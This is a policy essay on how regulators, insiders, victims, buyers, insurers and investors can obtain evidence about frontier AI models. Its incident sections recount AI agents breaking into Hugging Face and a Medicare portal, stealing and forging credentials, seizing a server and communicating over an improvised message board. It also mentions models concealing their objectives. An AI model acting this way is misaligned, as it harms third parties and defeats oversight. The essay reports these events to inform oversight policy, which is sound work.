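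Small sites are a more serious problem. A 50 MW data centre is half the size that Epoch AI normally tracks, yet it could run about 23,000 Blackwell chips. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, these chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 25 days. A developer could also spread its chips over several smaller buildings that would each look unremarkable from above. Chip records are more useful here than images, because they show how many chips a company has bought even if nobody knows where it put them.

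Physical evidence can give an overseer grounds to demand a test, but it can't show whether a model has a dangerous skill, because two developers can use the same amount of computing power and end up with models of very different ability. Shavit's hashes could later help confirm that the model handed over for testing is one that the developer's chips trained.

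## Insiders, victims and incident reports

Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, and satellite images and chip records do not show what the model has done. The people most likely to know how it behaves are the staff who work with it and anyone whose computers it breaks into. Each group had part of the evidence about two breaches by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026.

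### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed within days, when software that uses a language model to sort security alerts linked several suspicious signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous agent system that had stolen credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried to analyse these with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack commands in the logs, so staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead. They could not tell which model the attacking system had used.

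OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 19 July a monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but nobody there connected it with Hugging Face at first. A day later, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. When OpenAI passed the credentials on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach of its own systems. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

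That announcement, from OpenAI (2026), credited the company's security team with discovering the activity internally. The team did find it on OpenAI's own systems, but not until three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The announcement also mentioned a "pre-release model". A week later, OpenAI clarified that this was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. A law requiring tests before public release would therefore not have covered it.

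Some of OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server and took it offline. Testing resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the importance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these events as warnings that OpenAI failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. But an employee who saw only one of them would have had little reason to expect an attack on another company.

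### Eighty-four days to an email

On 18 June, another OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending during an internal test. It got around the blocks on a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and read non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. Its timeline doesn't mention the agency detecting the breach before OpenAI's email of 10 September.

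OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It began the review because of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Hugging Face's vigilance may therefore have helped expose this breach, though OpenAI's own alert of 19 July might have prompted the same review.

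The email came 84 days after the breach, with 55 of those days before 12 August and 29 after it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the last 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and that the breach did not come up.

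The government lost time too. OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox that the agency checked once a day. Security staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, but rated the impact as "low". The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on 19 September. Victims can also have their own reasons to keep an incident quiet. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

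| Fact | Hugging Face | Services Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody had broken in | Found it alone | Learned it from OpenAI |
| What the intruder did | Reconstructed it from its own logs | Could check OpenAI's account against its logs |
| An AI agent was responsible | Worked it out alone | Learned it from OpenAI |
| Whose agent it was | Had clues, but confirmed it only with OpenAI | Learned it from OpenAI |
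| Which model it was, its task and its missing safeguards | Needed OpenAI's records | Needed OpenAI's records |

Accounts of the Australian breach still differ. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that officials said the agent's contact with three other government sites appeared to be normal use of public information. According to the later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Investigators need records from both the developer and the victim to settle such questions.

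### Legal protection for insiders

An OpenAI employee who wanted to warn the authorities in June would have had limited protection under California's SB 53. Its whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That might include a security responder but not a researcher who came across the message board by chance.

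The subject matter is also narrow. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that it poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Agents passing notes on an internal server would not obviously meet that standard. California's general employment law protects other workers who report suspected legal violations, but a model can behave alarmingly without anyone breaking the law.

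| | California SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Cover the AI Act since August 2026 | Bill introduced in May 2025 |
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others | Employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses, and failure to respond to substantial and specific dangers |
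| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can act | Employer, national authorities or the AI Office, and the public in limited cases | Federal authorities, Congress or the employer |
| Remedy for retaliation | Court order and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

The federal bill would have suited the June situation better, because an employee could report a failure to respond to a danger without proving that the company had broken a law. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department took too long to decide. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

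The EU protects the widest range of people. Its AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, before the legal protection began. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but the remedies come from the member states' national laws, so the engineer probably can't rely on a European court to get their job back if they are fired for it.

There is little evidence yet of how well these protections work. California's attorney general does not have to publish anonymised summaries of whistleblowers' reports until 2027. The AI Office's known inquiries into the summer's incidents followed disclosures by the companies, and no employee is publicly known to have prompted those inquiries.

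Contracts can discourage people from reporting even when the law protects them. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. SB 53 now bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, and the EU's rules override similar agreements. American trade secrets law also protects people who confidentially give a secret to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. An employee who gives the same document to a journalist usually has much weaker protection.

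Equity can discourage insiders from reporting even without such a contract. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year and holds shares worth $5 million. If the company fired her and she spent a year out of work, double back pay under the federal bill would come to $600,000. She would lose the same amount if a scandal cut the share price by 12%, even if nobody retaliated. She might also worry that the company would exclude her from the next chance to sell her shares.

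Retaliation is hard to prove because companies often reorganise teams and cancel projects for ordinary reasons. SB 53 helps by shifting the burden of proof to the developer once an employee shows that her report contributed to how she was treated. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. Anonymity offers less protection when few people could have made the report. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the prototype behind most of the July attack, so managers could probably have narrowed an anonymous report about it to a few people.

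### What developers have to report

Overseers should not have to depend on employees who risk their careers to report problems. Several laws require developers to report serious incidents themselves, but the laws define these incidents differently.

| Regime | Incidents covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its own model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
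| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, broadly as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for cybersecurity breaches |
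| Australia's plan | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, not yet defined | Not yet set |

The Hugging Face breach did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty, according to Goyal and colleagues, because the law covers only death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. This is probably the right conclusion, but the evaluation exception is narrower than that summary suggests. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to see whether agents would forge an administrator's credentials on OpenAI's own server. A regulator could therefore argue that the exception did not apply, but would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which would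 be difficult for a breach that injured nobody. The developer is also the first to judge whether the duty applies, and if it decides that it does not, the state may never hear about the incident.

In the Australian case, a 15-day reporting deadline starting at discovery would have shortened the 84-day delay by only two weeks. OpenAI found the breach on 12 August, so it would have had to report by 27 August. The deadline would not have affected the 55 days before the discovery. A useful law would also require developers to keep logs of their agents' activity and search them regularly, because they cannot report incidents they have not found.

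Australia's rapid review of the Medicare breach made 18 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman, one was to consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and agents' cyber incidents, with deadlines. Both 2026 breaches would fit that description even if they hurt nobody. The review also recommended exploring legal protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Alongside these protections, it proposed an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm, as Mayger (2026) describes in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*. Without the protections, that offence could give a developer a reason to hide an incident nobody else had noticed.

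The government accepted all 18 recommendations and plans to introduce a bill in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a reporting duty and acknowledged that notification was currently up to them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

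Defining a reportable incident will be hard. If one agent run in a million misbehaves, a developer with a billion runs will have 1,000 cases, most of them trivial. A regulator could ask for immediate notice whenever an agent reaches another party's systems without permission, and a periodic summary of incidents that stayed inside the company.

OpenAI's reporting framework, published on 16 September, puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI has a sensible security reason to delay the public announcement, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But the victim needs to know at once, and so does a regulator that can check whether anyone told the victim.

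### Reports from victims and users

Victims can report an incident without waiting for the developer to decide whether it meets a legal definition. Hugging Face went to the police and the public before it knew who had attacked it. SB 53 also requires California's emergency services office to accept reports from members of the public. People can make such reports even if the developer refuses to cooperate or is abroad, and investigators can compare the victim's logs with the developer's account.

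The weakness of relying on victims is that they may not be able to tell whose agents attacked them. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online, and staged files in an account belonging to an innocent customer of another service. An investigator following those traces would have reached the wrong person first. If the developer had been abroad and refused to compare evidence, Hugging Face might have spent months trying to prove whose agents they were.

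Users can report a released model that deletes their files or lies to them, but they may not be able to tell whether the model or the software around it is at fault. If the harm stays inside the company, as when an agent sabotages the company's safety research, there may be no outside user or victim to report it.

These reports almost always come after something has gone wrong, and their absence is only weak evidence that a developer is safe. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has had a serious internal incident this year, and a 20% chance that such an incident would become public by the end of the year. A year without reports should lower the overseer's estimate only to about 44% (0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5)). Incidents are probably even less likely to become public in countries where employees have no legal protection, so a year without reports there should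 change the estimate even less.

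## Making refusal costly: fines, market access, procurement, hosting and insurance

Governments can fine a developer that withholds evidence or shut it out of a market. Private companies can also make withholding evidence expensive, because a developer may need them to host its model, list its app, provide insurance or buy its shares.

### When a penalty is large enough

A developer that cares only about money complies when

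p × (F + L) / (1 + r)^t > G

Here p is the chance that the penalty arrives, F is the fine, L is the profit lost through exclusion from a market, and G is the gain from refusing. t is the number of years before the penalty arrives, and r is the yearly rate at which the developer discounts future losses.

The hypothetical developer described earlier, with a turnover of €20 billion, could face an EU fine of up to 3% of that, or €600 million. It makes a fifth of its sales in the EU and keeps 30% of that revenue as profit, or €1.2 billion a year. Testing would delay a release and cost it €500 million, which it would save by refusing. Two years' exclusion from the EU would cost it €2.4 billion. The table uses a discount rate of 10%.

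| Expected cost of refusing | Certain and immediate | Certain, after two years | 50% chance, after two years | 20% chance, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of turnover | €600 million | €496 million | €248 million | €99 million |
| Two years' exclusion from the EU | €2.4 billion | €1.98 billion | €992 million | €397 million |

An immediate fine would be barely enough to persuade this developer to comply. A fine that came two years later would not be enough, even if the developer were certain to receive it. Exclusion after the same delay would still persuade the developer if it thought the chance of being excluded was more than about 25%.

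In the second row, the ban lasts two years whatever the developer does. In practice, a regulator would probably lift it once the developer complied. The developer could therefore refuse for two years, give in on the day the ban began and lose very little. To prevent this, a regulator also has to charge the developer for the time it spent refusing, for example through daily penalties.

Developers also differ in how much they gain by refusing. A developer that expects a good result gains little, while one that expects the test to force its best model off the market might gain €5 billion, more than any amount in the table. Fixed penalties are therefore least effective against the developers that expect the worst results.

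The EU's maximum fine also depends on the previous year's turnover, which can be badly out of date. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to figures collected by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The largest possible fine in 2026, at 3% of 2025 revenue, would have been about $138 million, less than one day's revenue at the third-quarter rate. A fine in 2027, based on 2026 revenue, could be several times larger.

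### Silence as bad news

Under some conditions, developers would disclose their test results without any threat. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why in separate papers in 1981. Suppose ten developers have models with safety scores from 1 to 10. Each developer knows its model's score and can prove it for free, and buyers pay more for a model they expect to be safer.

If nobody discloses, buyers expect the average score, 5.5, so developers with 6 or more gain by proving theirs. Buyers then know that a silent developer has at most 5 and expect 3, so developers with 4 or 5 also gain by disclosing. As more developers disclose, the expected score falls to 2 and then to 1.5, until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by disclosing.

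For frontier models, this process can stop early because proving a score may expose trade secrets. If that exposure hurts a developer as much as losing two points, a developer that scores 5 ends up with the equivalent of 3, which is what buyers already assume about a developer that stays silent. Half the developers then have no reason to disclose.

A developer may also be silent for an innocent reason, such as being too small to afford the test. Suppose half of the silent developers never ran it and would have averaged 5.5, while the other half are hiding scores of 1, 2 and 3. Buyers would expect 3.75 from a silent developer, so the developers with bad scores do better by staying silent. A developer can also create its own excuse by not running the test.

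Buyers may not draw the inference. Most people who use a chatbot have never heard of dangerous-capability tests, so they don't notice when the results are missing. A buyer who does notice may not care much, since the victims of an engineered pathogen would mostly be other people. I expect market pressure to produce better evidence about reliability, which customers pay for, than about catastrophic risk.

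### No evidence, no sale

A government can instead bar a developer from selling a model until it supplies the evidence. American drug companies, for example, have to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they market it. China has required filings for generative AI services since 2023, according to a security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act, by contrast, generally lets a developer sell a general-purpose model before answering questions about it.

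Under a rule of this kind, the hypothetical developer would lose about €23 million in EU profit for every week it held out, so its €500 million gain would be gone after 22 weeks. The regulator wouldn't have to prove a violation or collect a fine. Buyers wouldn't have to guess what a developer's silence meant, because a developer that stayed silent would have nothing on sale.

But a slow regulator would delay honest developers too. If ten developers each released a model every ten weeks, the EU's 36-person evaluation unit would have to assess 52 models a year. Approving models automatically when the regulator missed a deadline would protect developers from delays but would let some models through untested. The rule alone also wouldn't establish whether the evidence is true, so a regulator would still need to test the model and check later that customers received the same one.

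### Italy, OpenAI and DeepSeek

Several kinds of gatekeeper could impose a condition like this, but few have asked for evidence about dangerous capabilities.

| Gatekeeper | Evidence it could demand | What it has done so far |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Whatever the law allows, including access to the model in the EU | Italy asked DeepSeek about personal data |
| Government buyers | Anything the seller will agree to in a contract | The Pentagon demanded looser limits on use |
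| Cloud marketplaces | Test reports, and their own tests before listing | Microsoft tested DeepSeek R1 |
| App stores | Declarations about the app and its data | Mostly privacy and content checks |
| Weight-hosting sites | Documentation and test results before publication | Mostly optional documentation |
| Insurers | Test results, security records and past incidents | Simulation tests for some small policies |
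| Securities regulators | Facts that matter to investors | General warnings about risk |

Italy offers the clearest case of a regulator restricting an AI service over missing information. In January 2025, its data protection authority asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot how they handled personal data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data (Italian Data Protection Authority, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

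The order did not immediately produce the missing information and was hard to enforce. DeepSeek's app was unavailable in Italian app stores, but datenschutz notizen reports that the authority had found the web version still working. Anyone running the downloaded weights on their own machine was unaffected, since no data went to DeepSeek.

The same authority had much more success with OpenAI. It blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and the service returned a few weeks later after OpenAI met the authority's demands, according to Security Affairs' *Italy’s data protection authority Garante blocked the DeepSeek AI platform*. The authority imposed a €15 million fine only in December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI responded to the block within weeks because it wanted to be in Italy.

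DeepSeek did eventually settle with another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which closed its investigation in January 2026 after the company promised to tell users more clearly that its answers might be wrong, according to PYMNTS's *Italy Closes Antitrust Probe Into DeepSeek After AI Disclosure Commitments* (2026). That settlement did not cover the data protection case, and there is no public sign that the 2025 order has ended. Neither case involved dangerous-capability tests, so they are evidence only about market pressure in general.

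### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government buyer can ask for more than most regulators can, because the seller is free to decline the contract. It could require access to the weights, quick reporting of incidents or an evaluator inside the company as a condition of the contract. The June executive order created no such condition. According to SecureWorld, it is unclear whether Congress will make pre-release testing a condition of eligibility for government contracts.

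The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was instead over how the department could use Claude. The department began using the model in March 2025 and in September insisted on having it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Talks failed, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation stopped defence contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

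The Pentagon argues that a commander can't depend on software that may refuse an order. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the department's fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations.

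Anthropic argues that the Pentagon used a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to punish the company for its views on AI safety. Its supporters can cite Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is critical of the ruling and notes that the government kept using Claude after declaring it a risk, and that Anthropic had resolved the refusals.

In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one.

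The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The Washington majority held that the Pentagon did not have to show malice, and that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

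Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the surviving designation remained in force. Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

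The Pentagon has a good argument for buying a different product. Its argument for restricting what its contractors use is weaker when a refusal could not endanger their work. Neither measure was meant to find out whether Claude was dangerous. In May, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that Anthropic was already letting CAISI test its models and had renegotiated their agreement during the dispute. That cooperation did not protect Anthropic from the Pentagon's restrictions.

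Other developers may conclude that anything they show one agency could help another agency in a contract dispute with them. A government that wanted to use purchasing to get safety evidence could reduce this fear by publishing the required tests in advance and keeping the results from officials who negotiate terms of use.

The case also suggests that losing a large customer doesn't always change a developer's mind. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed the amount. Anthropic still kept both restrictions, and in November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public.

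### Marketplaces, app stores and download sites

Cloud marketplaces, which sell access to other companies' models alongside their own, are well placed to ask for evidence because they can test a model before they list it. When Microsoft added DeepSeek R1 to its marketplace in January 2025, it said it had put the model through red teaming (simulated attacks) and safety evaluations. Microsoft did not need DeepSeek's permission for the tests because the weights were public. With a closed model, a marketplace could require the developer to share its internal test results or give an outside evaluator access.

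Cloud marketplaces have little commercial reason to be strict. thezvi reports that Anthropic has committed to spending $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses them. A cloud company that dropped Claude from its marketplace over a missing test report would hurt a major customer, in which it may also have invested.

A marketplace could also use a demand for more safety evidence to hold back a rival. Anthropic warned investors that these cloud companies could favour their own models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Regulators could address both problems by requiring every marketplace to ask for the same evidence for all models, including its own.

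App stores have less leverage over developers. Apple and Google review apps for privacy and harmful content, and they require developers to declare what data an app collects. They can inspect the app, but the model usually runs on a server, where the developer can update it at any time. A store could require a certificate from an accredited auditor, but neither company's published rules currently require dangerous-capability results. Users can also bypass the store by opening the same chatbot in a browser, as they could with DeepSeek in Italy.

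Sites that host weights could have more effect on open models, because they can delay publication, which is the last chance to prevent copying. Hugging Face encourages developers to publish a "model card" describing a model's uses and limits, but developers decide how much to include. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, after people had already copied it. Requiring test results before upload would allow a check before copying starts, but a developer could use another site. The French company Mistral released one of its models in 2023 through a file-sharing link that needed no hosting site.

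### Insurers

An insurer covering a developer's losses can ask for test results, security records and past incidents to judge how likely those losses are, and can raise the price or refuse cover if the answers are poor. Insurers often base AI policies on simulation tests of how frequently a model makes errors, which *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, calls a "de facto audit". Insurance also gives a developer some reason to be honest, because an insurer can often refuse to pay if a customer hid an important fact, though this helps only after something has gone wrong.

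Nobody sells enough cover to matter to the largest developers. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, about 0.14% of Anthropic's $35 billion revenue in the year to September 2026, so losing such a policy would hardly affect the company. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). A law that made developers insure against catastrophe would require cover that no insurer currently sells.

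Many insurers are also becoming less willing to cover AI risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for injury and property damage arising from the technology from a business's general liability policy, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Jones Day (2026) reported in April that the insurer Berkley had written a broader exclusion, which Berkley calls "absolute".

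It is unclear how widely insurers use these exclusions. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026), a Verisk executive said in July that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. By October AIG and Chubb had the option to use them, but AIG said it adopts all of Verisk's standard forms automatically, so having the option does not show that it has applied the exclusions to anyone. Verisk was also considering exclusions for AI agents.

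Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the trend towards AI exclusions. Its chief executive warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*), and the firm has told insurers that it will recommend competitors to clients who face an AI exclusion. The objection is reasonable, although Marsh earns its money by arranging insurance. Some insurers are meanwhile adding AI cover. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that Cowbell plans to offer a policy from 1 January 2027 for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents.

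Insurance exclusions for AI damage are mostly bad for oversight, because an insurer that won't pay for the damage has no reason to examine the model. Exclusions could still create some indirect pressure if businesses that had to bear their own losses asked developers for better evidence, but most of those businesses are too small to negotiate with a frontier developer.

Insurance can even discourage companies from keeping records. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could sometimes deny executives liability cover over a safety problem reported internally under the White House accord. The risk of losing cover gives executives a reason to prefer that such problems not be reported in writing.

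### What investors get to see

A company that sells shares to the American public must tell investors about its important risks, and can face lawsuits and penalties if it misleads them. Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that SpaceX, which also develops frontier models, used 38 of more than 250 pages. The difference may be due more to how the two companies' lawyers write than to the models themselves.

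Anthropic has warned that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly. Nolan adds that the company's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment (how far they behave as intended) "may decline".

These admissions are useful because a false statement would carry legal risk. But they mostly describe what could happen, and a company protects itself by listing every danger it can think of. An investor can't tell which tests a model failed from such a list. Under the 1981 theory, a warning that every developer can give without losing anything does not distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

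Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes a second prospectus covering the risks to people other than investors. Congress could require one that includes test results in a standard form. Under current rules, the Securities and Exchange Commission can question a company about facts that affect its share value, but a danger to the public matters only if it could also hurt investors. A developer that stays private or lists its shares abroad may owe American investors very little information.

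### The cost and limits of exclusion

A ban also hurts customers who had no part in the developer's decision. A hospital that built its record system around a model has to replace that model, and may switch to one that is less well tested. Governments know this, which makes their threats less believable. The Pentagon planned to phase out Anthropic's products over six months instead of ending their use immediately. The Commerce Department lifted its export restrictions on two Anthropic models in late June, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. A regulator could protect existing customers by banning only new sales, but the developer would then keep most of its income while refusing to cooperate.

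Exclusion is weaker still against open-weight models, because downloaded copies outlast a ban and the developer may never have earned much from that country.

A developer can also keep a model off the market and use it only for its own research, in which case a ban on selling that model costs it nothing. A government could threaten the developer's other products, but a rich developer can go a long time without customers. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its share sale. Its cloud contracts total around $450 billion over seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year. That money alone could have covered the cloud bills for two to three years, leaving aside salaries and other commitments.
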